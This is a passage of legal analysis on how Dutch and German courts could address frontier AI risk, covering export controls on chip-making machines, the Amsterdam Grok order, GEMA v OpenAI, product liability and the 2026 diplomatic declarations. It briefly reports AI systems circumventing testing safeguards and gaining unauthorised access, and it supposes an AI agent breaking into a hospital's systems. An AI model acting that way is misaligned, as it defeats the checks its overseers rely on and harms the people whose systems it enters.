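In February 2026, the Constitutional Court refused to hear a related complaint against licences to export German transmissions for Israeli tanks. The complainant was a Palestinian in Gaza whose wife and infant daughter had died in Israeli attacks. Courts in Frankfurt and Kassel had already held that the foreign trade rules gave him no enforceable rights (Völkerrechtsblog's *Arms Trade Litigation Before the German Federal Constitutional Court*). The Kassel court also called such licences "normatively neutral", because Germany does not influence how the recipient uses the goods (Völkerrechtsblog's *The Illusion of Compliance*).

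The German Federal Constitutional Court held that the state's duty to protect human rights generally gives individuals no right to a specific measure, according to *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses constitutional complaint against arms exports to Israel* (2026) by ECCHR, a human rights organisation that supported the complainant. Two ECCHR lawyers object in *Discretion Without Limits* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) that the judges treated the existence of export rules as evidence that the rules protect people.

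An individual who challenged a German export licence over AI would probably fail in the same way. German companies supply important technology for making AI chips. Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf the lasers for the most advanced chip-making machines. But they deliver these parts to a Dutch company, and trade in such goods within the EU normally needs no export licence.

### What the two states contribute

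That Dutch company is ASML, in Veldhoven, and its machines are the most important Dutch contribution to frontier AI. They use light to print circuits on silicon. ASML is the only commercial supplier of the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these to make most of the chips on which American developers train their models. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and since 2023 it has also required licences to export some older types.

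Computing centres on Dutch and German soil are another contribution. States have more control over the centres they fund than over private ones. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, cost about €500 million, half from the EU and half from German public funds. It has around 24,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations per second. A training run that used the whole machine at 40% of that speed would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about twelve days. But the leading models need far more computation, and many projects share the machine.

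The German authorities can set conditions on the computing time they allocate. They could, for example, require anyone who trains a large model on JUPITER to have it tested before publishing it. The CERN decision gives them a legal as well as a policy reason to do so, because it imposes a stricter duty on a state that takes part in creating a catastrophic risk.

The Netherlands and Germany also buy AI models, though their purchases contribute little to frontier development. But when a state connects a model to a sensitive system, it creates a danger at home that the state itself can remove.

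### The F-35 ruling

Dutch courts have gone further than German ones on export licences. The Netherlands hosts a regional warehouse for American F-35 fighter jet parts, and a general licence from 2016 allowed deliveries from there to Israel. Oxfam Novib and two other organisations sued the State over the deliveries. In February 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use its F-35s for serious violations of international humanitarian law in Gaza. It gave the State seven days to stop the exports.

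On 3 October 2025, the Dutch Supreme Court held that the Court of Appeal should not have assessed that risk itself. An EU decision on military exports, Common Position 2008/944, requires member states to refuse a licence if the risk is clear. The minister assesses the risk and has some discretion, but had not properly applied this test when reviewing the licence after the war in Gaza began. The Supreme Court ordered a new assessment within six weeks and kept the exports on hold until then.

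A Dutch court can therefore make a minister reconsider a licence under the correct legal test, set a deadline and suspend exports in the meantime. It cannot normally decide the outcome. A general ban is much harder to obtain than the review of a particular licence. In November 2025, the Court of Appeal in The Hague refused other organisations' request for a complete halt to arms exports to Israel.

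### Who decides on chip-making machines

Chip-making machines come under Regulation 2021/821 on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Trade policy is an exclusive power of the Union, so member states can restrict these exports only as far as EU law allows. The regulation allows a good deal:

- The Union keeps a common list of goods that need a licence, but national authorities decide on individual applications. Taking a licence away from ASML does not require the Commission's approval.
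- Under Article 9, a member state can require a licence for goods that are not on the list, or ban their export, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used this power for the older machines.
- The Union has itself authorised exports of most listed goods to certain countries, including the United States but not Taiwan. The Dutch authorities therefore have more control over deliveries to TSMC in Taiwan than over deliveries to its factories in Arizona.

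In Werner (1995), a case about a German furnace destined for Libya, the Court of Justice held that public security, as a ground for restricting exports, covers a country's external as well as internal security. A catastrophe caused by AI would fall within that ground, although a general fear would hardly justify an export ban. The AI Act does not prevent such a ban on chip-making machines, because it does not regulate their export.

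Suppose a Dutch foundation asks a court to make the minister reconsider ASML's licences for Taiwan. The F-35 ruling would help only partly, because the dual-use regulation does not require a state to refuse a licence if the goods could contribute to a dangerous AI model. Under Article 15, the authorities must consider all relevant factors, including security policy and the intended use. If the minister had ignored serious evidence about AI, a court could perhaps order a new decision that took it into account, but the minister could then grant the same licences again with better reasons.

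A suspension of exports during the review is unlikely. In the F-35 case, the law required the state to refuse the export if the risk of violations was clear, and the parts went straight into aircraft that might be used to commit them. A chipmaking machine in Taiwan, by contrast, prints chips for phones and cars as well as data centres, and several companies make their own decisions before any of those chips is used to train a dangerous model.

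The Dutch government said in 2023 that it was tightening export controls partly to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable military uses and weapons of mass destruction. Claimants could present this as a standard the State has already accepted. It would help them much more in a case about exports to a Chinese weapons programme than in one about chips for an American company, because the United States is a Dutch ally.

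### If development continues elsewhere

The State would object that developers can replace whatever the Netherlands or Germany withholds. In Urgenda, the Dutch State similarly warned that companies would move production to countries with weaker climate rules. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because the State had not substantiated the risk. But in the Shell case, another panel of the same court doubted that an order would help if competitors took over Shell's sales.

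The State could easily substantiate the objection for most AI contributions. A company that cannot use a computer in Jülich can rent one in Texas, and losing one government contract will not stop it from training its next model. The carbon budget argument does not overcome the objection, because a developer that moves its training abroad does not reduce the danger.

Chip-making machines are the exception, because TSMC cannot buy comparable ones from anyone else. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that had not yet produced working chips. Stopping new deliveries would slow the growth of the chip supply over several years, but chipmakers would still have their existing machines, and developers might partly compensate with more efficient training methods.

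Claimants would need expert evidence on how long a replacement would take and how much computing power the restriction would keep from frontier developers. They would also have to show that the delay makes people safer, for instance by giving researchers time to solve a particular safety problem before companies build more capable models. Under KlimaSeniorinnen, a real prospect of reducing the harm is enough, so they would not have to prove that the restriction would prevent a catastrophe.

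The State could still argue that a restriction would increase the danger. Stopping deliveries to Taiwan would mainly affect American developers and could help Chinese competitors catch up. Claimants would have to show that Chinese gains would not cancel out the benefit, which requires a judgement about American and Chinese companies and governments. Dutch and German courts usually leave such judgements to the government. A halt would also be extremely expensive for ASML, which had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, and the State could call that burden disproportionate.

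A claim about the state's own participation would largely avoid this dispute. If researchers used publicly funded computing time to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the German authorities could not excuse themselves by saying that an American company might have trained the same model. Under the CERN test, a state must stop taking part in a catastrophic risk once there is a plausible and scientifically serious account of how the harm could occur. A German court could then require the authorities to assess that risk before they allocate more computing time to the project.

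## Court orders against foreign developers

A state sued over a foreign AI model can argue that it does not control the developer. Claimants can avoid this defence by suing the developer directly, as a Dutch foundation did in 2026 over images made with the chatbot Grok.

A suit against a foreign developer depends on whether the AI Act binds the company, whether a national court has jurisdiction over it, and whether anyone can enforce the court's order. The Act can bind a Californian company even if Dutch courts have no jurisdiction over it, and a Dutch court that does have jurisdiction may issue an order that cannot be enforced in California.

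### Which foreign companies the Act binds

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to every provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign companies that provide or use an AI system if its output is used in the EU. If a recruitment firm in New York uses AI to rank candidates for an employer in Rotterdam, the Act applies even if nobody in the EU has access to the system.

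*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the rule on outputs as covering both models and systems, but Article 2(1)(c) mentions only systems. So if a company keeps its best model off the EU market, Chapter V would not apply to that model merely because a Dutch company buys a report written with it.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market. Providers of open-source models need one only if the model has systemic risk. The representative checks that the provider has met its duties, keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why.

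A foreign provider's authorised representative under the AI Act is of little use to a private claimant, because the Act neither authorises it to accept a summons nor makes it liable for the provider's breaches. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, allows authorities to hold a platform's representative liable.

### Jurisdiction over a company abroad

The AI Act leaves it to other laws to determine which court may hear a dispute. For defendants based in the EU, the Brussels I bis Regulation applies. It lets claimants sue a company where it is based or, in tort cases, where the harmful event "occurred or may occur". The Court of Justice held in Henkel (2002) that an earlier version of the tort rule also covered suits to prevent harm. A Dutch court could therefore hear a claim that OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary endangers people in the Netherlands.

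For most claims against companies outside the EU, each member state applies its own rules on jurisdiction. Dutch and German courts can both hear tort claims if the tort takes effect in their country. A Dutch court that has jurisdiction over one defendant can also hear closely connected claims against others. German courts can hear financial claims against a foreign company with assets in Germany if the dispute has a sufficient link to the country.

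Jurisdiction is less clear when a danger threatens every country equally. In Bolagsupplysningen (2017), an Estonian company wanted a Swedish website to remove comments about it. The Court of Justice reasoned that removal affects readers everywhere, so only a court with jurisdiction over the entire damage can order it. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary could argue that retraining a model likewise affects users everywhere, so claimants must sue in Ireland. Dutch residents could reply that the same ruling gives jurisdiction over the entire damage to the courts where the victim's main interests lie.

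### The Grok ruling

In late December 2025, the social network X let its users edit other people's photos with Grok. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. On 4 February 2026, Offlimits, a Dutch foundation against online abuse, demanded that the companies behind X and Grok stop this. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Offlimits went to court because it found the regulators too slow.

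The Amsterdam District Court (2026) decided the case on 26 March, five weeks after Offlimits applied. It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for urgent disputes. By comparison, the European Commission opened an investigation of X over Grok under the Digital Services Act on 26 January, and the investigation was still undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) published *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

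#### Jurisdiction and standing

Offlimits sued xAI, which develops Grok, and two companies that run X. Offlimits based its claim about undressed images of real people on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Article 79(2) GDPR lets people sue the company responsible for processing their data in the member state where they live. Under their privacy policies, xAI and X's Irish company are responsible for Dutch residents' data, so the court had jurisdiction over both.

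The judge treated Offlimits itself as the person whose data was at stake. An appeal court might question this, since a foundation has no personal data of its own under the GDPR, though the people it represents do.

Images of child sexual abuse do not always involve personal data, because the child may be fictional, so Offlimits relied on Dutch tort law for these images. The Brussels I bis Regulation gave the court jurisdiction over the Irish company, and the Dutch rule on connected claims extended that jurisdiction to the American companies. Dutch law applied because both sides had argued on that basis.

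Offlimits did not have to name the victims or show how many people supported it, because it was acting in the public interest and did not seek damages. A foundation concerned about catastrophic risk could rely on the same lighter standing rules.

#### The evidence and the grounds

The companies agreed that Grok should not produce such images and disputed only whether it still did. On 6 March, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok could still produce intimate images of real people without consent. Three days later, Offlimits uploaded a photo of a real man and obtained a video of him undressing. The companies also argued that child abuse images were now impossible to make, but said that no technical safeguard can guarantee full compliance. They had not tested requests that mentioned a child's age, because such requests are illegal.

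The judge found that reasonable doubt about the safeguards was enough to justify an order. Generating images that undress people without their consent breaches the GDPR. Helping users create child abuse material breaches the unwritten standard of care in Dutch tort law, which Milieudefensie also relied on against Shell. The companies objected that users write the requests and Grok is only a tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is itself liable for them.

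Jahangir connects this reasoning to Russmedia, a December 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice that the Amsterdam judge did not cite. In that case, the Court held the operator of an online marketplace jointly responsible for personal data in a user's advertisement. Jahangir points out that the Grok ruling goes further because Grok generates the content itself.

#### Three companies, three bans

| Company | Based in | What the order forbids |
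|---|---|---|
| xAI | California | Making or spreading sexual images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent; making, spreading or possessing child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands |
| X Corp | Texas | Offering Grok on X while xAI violates the ban on undressing |
| X Internet Unlimited Company | Ireland | Offering Grok on X while xAI violates either ban |

X Corp got the narrowest ban because it does not offer X in the Netherlands. A Dutch resident still suffers harm in the Netherlands if X Corp spreads an undressed image of them in the United States. But the judge held that a Dutch court cannot rule on images of fictional people that circulate outside the Netherlands. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the ruling, in which the judge accepted jurisdiction over X Corp for both claims.

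Offlimits (2026) maintains that the order applies worldwide, because Grok does not check where the people in a photo live. This is right in practice, because xAI could not comply by blocking Dutch users when someone in Texas can upload a photo of a woman in Utrecht. xAI must either recognise Dutch residents in photos, which is hardly possible, or stop Grok from undressing anyone without their consent. EU law does not forbid orders with such effects. In Glawischnig-Piesczek (2019), a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the Court of Justice held that the E-Commerce Directive allows a court to order worldwide removal within the limits of international law.

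The directive's home-country rule for online services would not necessarily have protected the Irish company either, because the directive does not apply to data protection. For the tort claim, the court would have needed one of the directive's permitted grounds, such as the protection of minors. It would not have had to ask Ireland to act first, because the directive does not require this in court proceedings.

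#### The penalty, and what happened next

Each company must pay €100,000 for every day it violates the order, up to €10 million. A company that ignored the order would reach its limit after 100 days, and Offlimits would then have to ask the court for a new penalty.

The AI Act's fines can be much larger, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited AI practices. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €700 million, or 70 times the Dutch limit. The limits for all three companies together come to only €30 million. A frontier developer could treat such a sum as a cost of doing business, though a court can set a higher penalty if it expects the developer to do so.

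The companies had four weeks to appeal. No appeal judgment appears to have been published by early December 2026, and it is not publicly known whether Offlimits has collected any penalties. Under Dutch law, a penalty falls due automatically with each violation, but the right to collect it normally expires after six months. If the company denies the violation, Offlimits would need new evidence similar to the March video.

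### After the EU's own ban

The AI Act itself has banned AI systems for making such images since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Council and the European Parliament added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, and Parliament adopted its position on the day of the Amsterdam ruling. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems built for this purpose and systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it.

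xAI could now argue that the Union has settled the matter and that a Dutch court may not demand more. The two standards do differ. A provider that took reasonable measures might comply with the Act even if an occasional image got through, while the Amsterdam order prohibits the image itself. The order also covers partial undressing. Under the Act, altering a picture does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of a person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity shown, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

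The order very probably still stands. Its ban on undressing rests on the GDPR, which is also EU law and which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves unaffected. Under Article 5(8), the Act's list of prohibited practices does not replace prohibitions in other EU laws. The ban on child abuse material is more open to challenge because it rests on Dutch law, but that law applies to any software, and EU law already requires member states to criminalise such material.

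Future claimants could also rely on the Act directly. Dutch tort law treats the breach of a statutory duty as unlawful if the duty protects the claimant's interests. In Muñoz (2002), a dispute about labels on table grapes, the Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce an EU regulation against a competitor in a civil court.

It is less certain whether a foundation could use Muñoz to make OpenAI comply with Chapter V. OpenAI would reply that the Commission has exclusive power to enforce that chapter. The foundation could argue that this exclusive power rules out enforcement by national authorities but not by civil judges, who already apply EU competition law alongside the Commission. The word "enforce" favours OpenAI, but the Court of Justice does not appear to have decided the point. If the foundation won on this point, a Dutch court could, without adding any national rule,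 order a developer to carry out a risk assessment that Article 55 already requires.

### GEMA v OpenAI

A Munich court ruled on both a chatbot's answers and the model behind them. GEMA, which manages the rights of composers and songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple requests.

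On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics. Although the models store only numbers, anyone could retrieve the lyrics from them, so the court considered the lyrics copied under copyright law. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover permanent storage in a model. It also held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's answers, because the company had chosen the training data and users had asked only simple questions.

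The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics, to disclose information about their use, and to pay damages. It rejected a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The judgment was open to appeal. A company that violates a German injunction of this kind faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation, payable to the state, not the claimant.

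The case helps claimants argue that the AI Act does not pre-empt national law. Chapter V requires providers to have a policy for respecting copyright, yet a German court still applied copyright law to a general-purpose model. But the Act's preamble expressly leaves the enforcement of copyright unaffected, and it contains no similar statement for a general duty to prevent catastrophes.

### From unlawful images to catastrophic risk

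In both cases, claimants could show the judge a specific output, such as a video or song lyrics, that existing law prohibited, and identify the people whose rights it violated. The order followed almost automatically from the violation, and the claimants could check compliance by repeating the same request.

A suit over catastrophic risk lacks most of this. The claimants could not submit a screenshot of a model escaping human control, because the harm they fear has not happened yet. They would have to show that today's training or testing methods make such an escape likely enough to be unlawful, using evidence held mostly by the company. The judge would then have to decide which methods are careful enough, which is the kind of standard that was missing in the Shell case.

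A claim about biological danger would be closer to the Grok case. Suppose a foundation hired virologists who got a chatbot to supply the missing steps for making a dangerous virus. They could show the judge the answers in a closed hearing. If the developer had publicly promised that its safeguards prevented this, the judge could doubt that promise, as the Amsterdam judge doubted xAI's. An order to block such answers for users in the Netherlands would be specific, and experts could test whether the company complied.

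The developer would still object that Article 55 already governs its safeguards. The foundation would have to show that a general duty of care, which also binds someone who sells a laboratory manual, continues to apply alongside the Act. A request to block particular answers would have a better chance than a request to suspend the whole model.

An order would be even easier to obtain after an actual intrusion, because the unlawful event would already have occurred and the victim would be known. If an AI agent had broken into the computer systems of a hospital in Utrecht, the hospital could ask a court to prohibit the developer from letting it happen again. The developer would then have to contain its agents more carefully even during tests abroad, because the harm would occur in the Netherlands.

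German residents would find it harder to bring such a case. German law lets certain associations sue companies over consumer protection and environmental law, but has no general equivalent of the Dutch public interest suit. An individual who sues to prevent harm must show a concrete threat to their own rights, which is harder to prove in a civil court when the danger is to everyone.

### Compensation under the new product liability rules

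Victims can also claim compensation after harm has occurred. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models released earlier stay under the old rules unless the manufacturer later modifies them substantially.

Liability under the directive is strict, so a victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible, and they presume a defect if the company refuses. They also presume a defect if the product violated mandatory safety requirements that protect against the harm in question. A breach of the AI Act could therefore help a victim in court even if the Commission never fined the company.

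The directive also makes it easier to find a defendant in the EU. If the manufacturer is based elsewhere, victims can also sue its importer or authorised representative. The definition of a representative is probably broad enough to cover the one a provider appoints under Article 54 of the AI Act. But a representative with few assets could not pay for a disaster without insurance or a guarantee from the developer.

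The directive leaves out much of what claimants over AI would want:

- It provides compensation, and no orders to prevent harm.
- Only natural persons can claim, for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of private data. A hospital cannot recover the cost of a shutdown.
- It does not cover purely financial loss or violations of privacy.
- It does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.
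- A manufacturer escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence.

The last defence could be important for AI, because a model's dangerous abilities may surprise even its developer. The old directive allowed member states to cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical products at €70 million or more, and the new one does not. A developer could therefore owe thousands of victims far more than before. That gives it a reason to be careful with moderate risks, but liability is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

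### Collecting money in Europe

A judgment against a foreign company is easiest to enforce if the company has assets in Europe. Other member states recognise a Dutch civil judgment without a separate procedure, but the Dutch court must fix the final amount of a penalty before authorities elsewhere, such as in Ireland, can collect it. Claimants could also seize the company's money in the Netherlands, including sums Dutch customers owe it.

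Claimants must choose the right defendant. A parent company and its subsidiary are legally separate, so a judgment against xAI in California does not normally let Offlimits seize the assets of X's Irish company, which is a good reason to sue both. But the Irish company can only switch off a service in Europe, while the American parent decides how to train and test the model. OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries, so claimants would face the same problem there.

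Small companies outside Europe are much harder to reach. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that most of the biggest undressing sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Although the ban applied to all ten leading sites, nine remained online, and the only one that appeared to have been taken down was governed by the law of an EU member state, Estonia (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026).

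*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for app stores, payment providers and web hosts to share responsibility. The Berlin data protection authority tried a similar approach in 2025, when it reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content because the Chinese company had not complied with its demand over data transfers to China. A court could also order intermediaries in Europe to cut off a service, but this would not remove DeepSeek's downloadable models from computers that already have them.

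### American and Chinese courts

No treaty obliges American or Chinese courts to enforce a Dutch or German civil judgment of this kind. The United States has signed but not ratified the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, and China has not joined it. The convention also excludes privacy and intellectual property, so it would not cover the main grounds in the Grok and GEMA cases.

In the United States, state law mostly governs the recognition of foreign judgments. California's statute covers final judgments for a sum of money, but not fines or other penalties. The Dutch daily penalty might qualify anyway, because it goes to the claimant. In de Fontbrune v. Wofsy (2016), a federal appeals court held that the statute covered a French penalty of €2 million against a San Francisco publisher that had reproduced photographs of Picasso's works. The court saw the penalty as a remedy for the rights holder.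 Offlimits would also face the objection that a summary ruling is not final.

That statute does not cover an order to change a model. An American judge could enforce such an order out of respect for the foreign court, but would refuse if it conflicted with fundamental American policy, such as free speech. xAI raised that argument against a Minnesota law that bans undressing tools (Stan, 2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US ‘nudify’ ban*). A federal appeals court blocked the law in October (The Jakarta Post, 2026, *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*). If the free speech argument ultimately succeeds against an American state, a Dutch order on the same subject has little chance in California. An order to keep an AI agent out of other people's computers would raise fewer free speech problems.

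Chinese courts recognise foreign judgments under a treaty or where they accept that the other country would recognise Chinese judgments. China has no treaty on civil judgments with the Netherlands or Germany. Its courts can also refuse recognition on grounds of sovereignty, security or public interest, and they would have an obvious reason to refuse an order restricting one of the country's leading AI models. Claimants would have more leverage over Alibaba, which has data centres in Frankfurt, than over DeepSeek.

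### If the company leaves

A developer can also comply by blocking users in the country concerned. In March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later after giving users more information and control over their data. OpenAI evidently considered the Italian market worth those changes, but retraining a frontier model or delaying its release would cost far more. A company ordered to do either might prefer to leave the Netherlands, a market of 18 million people.

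Blocking works well against harm to the users themselves but poorly against danger from users elsewhere, because someone in another country can design a virus with a chatbot without a Dutch internet connection. Users in the Netherlands could also get around the block by routing their traffic through a foreign server.

A developer that withdrew a model from the whole EU could still train and sell it in the United States. Chapter V would largely stop applying to the model, and the Commission could no longer threaten to remove it from the market. The AI Act would still cover foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, but Europeans would remain exposed to a model over which their authorities had less influence.

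## What national diplomatic commitments are worth in court

If a developer leaves the EU market, its own government is the main authority that can still impose safety rules on it. The Netherlands and Germany can try to influence that government through diplomacy, and in 2026 both called publicly for international control of frontier AI. Claimants might ask a court to hold the two states to those statements.

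### The Call and the Paris Declaration

On 21 September 2026, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten and German chancellor Friedrich Merz joined other leaders in a short statement on frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists signatories from 20 countries, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, put the number of countries at 21. The leaders wrote that AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They made three requests:

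- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

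The United States and China did not sign. Stanciuc points out that the UK, France, Japan and India were missing too.

Some of these countries signed a longer text in Paris on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK. Germany is not among them, but nine companies also signed, including the German company Black Forest Labs, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States and China are again missing, as are Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and all Chinese developers. The French presidency published the text under another name, as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

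In Paris, the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to sharing information about serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The French group CeSIA objects that the text lacks means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

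Neither text is a treaty, and neither contains rules on ratification or entry into force. Under the Dutch Constitution, parliament must normally approve a treaty before it binds the country. Dutch judges can set aside a statute because it conflicts with the ECHR, but not because it conflicts with the Call.

A state's public promise can bind it under international law even without a treaty. In the Nuclear Tests cases (1974), the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But those statements were precise, and France intended to be bound by them. The diplomatic texts on AI are much vaguer. A state also owes such a promise to other states, not to its own residents.

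### Proof that the state knows

A state's duty to act under the ECHR depends on its knowing of the danger, and even a non-binding text can be evidence of that knowledge. After its prime minister signed a statement that AI systems had escaped their safeguards, the Dutch government would struggle to argue in court that such escapes were purely speculative.

The Call mentions only "serious risks to safety and security". The Paris Declaration is more useful to Dutch claimants because it names the dangers they would describe, namely loss of control and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. German claimants cannot attribute that wording to their own government, but they can cite Merz's signature under the demand that AI remain under human control.

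Both texts are weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, because neither gives a probability and a government may support precautions against a risk it considers small.

### How Urgenda used targets that bound nobody

A non-binding text can also help a court decide how much the state must do. When the European Court of Human Rights interprets the ECHR, it looks for "common ground" in international texts and in the practice of European states. In Demir and Baykara (2008), Turkish courts had annulled a collective agreement between a town and a civil servants' trade union. The European Court ruled for the union, relying partly on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted.

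In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Supreme Court of the Netherlands applied this method to the climate targets. Dividing the effort among countries is normally a political task, and governments had kept the decisions of climate conferences non-binding for political reasons. The court still held that such decisions can help define a state's duty under the ECHR if they express a very widely shared view. It added that courts must show restraint and may do this only in clear-cut cases.

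The international record in Urgenda was unusually consistent. Seven climate conferences between 2007 and 2015 referred to the IPCC's range of 25–40% for emissions cuts, and the wording became firmer over time. In Cancún in 2010, the parties to the Kyoto Protocol recognised that developed countries as a group would have to make cuts in that range. In Durban a year later, they aimed for cuts of "at least" 25–40%.

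The Dutch government had also endorsed the range itself: in October 2009, the environment minister told parliament that cuts of 25–40% were necessary to stay on a "credible track" towards the two-degree target. To defend its later retreat to 20%, the government argued in court that there were "certainly possibilities" for speeding up after 2020, but it did not say what measures it would take. When the Court of Appeal asked, the State also admitted that reducing emissions in a straight line to its own 2050 target would mean a 28% cut by 2020.

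### Why the AI texts prove less

The AI texts contain no figure or deadline that a court could use in this way to calculate how far the Netherlands falls short. The Call refers to capability thresholds but does not define any. It asks for mandatory testing without specifying which models companies must test, which results should stop a release or when the requirement should begin. In Paris, the signatories recognised the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents.

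The AI texts also have much less support. Of the 46 members of the Council of Europe, 14 signed at least one of them, whereas nearly every country took part in the climate conferences. Both texts are only months old. Their demands would become better evidence of common ground if governments repeated them every year in more precise terms, as they did with the 25–40% range.

Mandatory testing before release is the most specific request in the Call. The State could answer that the AI Act already requires providers to evaluate systemic-risk models, and that the Netherlands may not add its own rule. But Article 55 of the Act does not expressly require the independent evaluation that the leaders also asked for. If the Dutch government opposed such a requirement in Brussels after supporting it in the Call, claimants could compare this to the unexplained change of climate target in 2011.

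A court could more easily check the promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers. EU law sets only minimum protections for them, so the Netherlands is free to add more. But Dutch law already protects workers who report dangers to public safety, and most people who know what happens inside frontier developers work abroad.

The companies' promises could be more useful in court than the governments' promises. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to be able to shut down their models even during training and internal use, where it is unclear how far the AI Act applies. A Dutch judge deciding how careful such a company must be could treat this promise as a standard the company has accepted.

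Under EU consumer law, a company can mislead consumers if it advertises that it follows a code of conduct and then breaks a firm, verifiable commitment in that code. German consumer associations can sue over this. In a case based on the Paris Declaration, they would have to show that it counts as a code of conduct, that the company used it in its marketing and that the breach could affect what consumers buy.

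### Neubauer and the duty to seek international solutions

In Neubauer, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court derived a duty to seek an international solution to climate change from Article 20a of the Basic Law, the article on the environment. It also said that Germany should avoid giving other countries reasons to undermine cooperation. Jahn (2022) reads the decision as giving international cooperation priority in climate protection, with the court helping to enforce what states have agreed. States have not yet reached an agreement on AI comparable to the Paris climate agreement.

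Probably no one could enforce the duty to seek international solutions, even for climate change. The court called Article 20a "justiciable", meaning that judges can apply it, but the article gives individuals no right of their own. It helped the complainants in Neubauer because any law that restricts freedom must be compatible with it. A government that fails to negotiate does not restrict anyone's freedom in this sense, so complainants would have no right on which to base a complaint. The court's order dealt only with the climate statute and required no diplomatic step.

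Complainants in an AI case would have to rely on the right to life instead. In Neubauer, the court similarly held that the state's duty to protect that right can include seeking a solution through international negotiations. But the government has wide discretion in foreign affairs, as the Ramstein case confirmed. In 1980, the court refused to order the government to do more for Rudolf Hess, Hitler's former deputy, whom the four Allied powers were holding in a Berlin prison. A court would probably intervene over AI only if the government did nothing at all, and Merz has already acted by signing the Call.

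Article 90 of the Dutch Constitution more generally requires the government to promote the development of the international legal order, but a judge could hardly derive from it an obligation to seek a particular treaty on AI.

### Which treaties member states may still make

A court willing to order negotiations would also have to consider EU law. Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the Union's exclusive external competence includes concluding any international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope".

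The rule comes from ERTA (1971), a case about a European agreement on the working hours of lorry crews. The European Community, the Union's predecessor, had already regulated those hours. The Court of Justice held that member states could no longer make commitments to other countries, individually or together, that affected the Community's rules. The Court let them finish that agreement because the talks had begun before the Community legislated.

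Whether a treaty affects EU rules depends on its content. In a 1993 opinion on an international convention about chemicals at work, the Court of Justice explained that member states can comply with both the convention and EU rules if each sets only minimum standards. Chapter V of the AI Act is not limited to minimum standards. A treaty that required a licence for frontier models, or prescribed tests before their release, would very probably affect it, and then only the Union could conclude the treaty.

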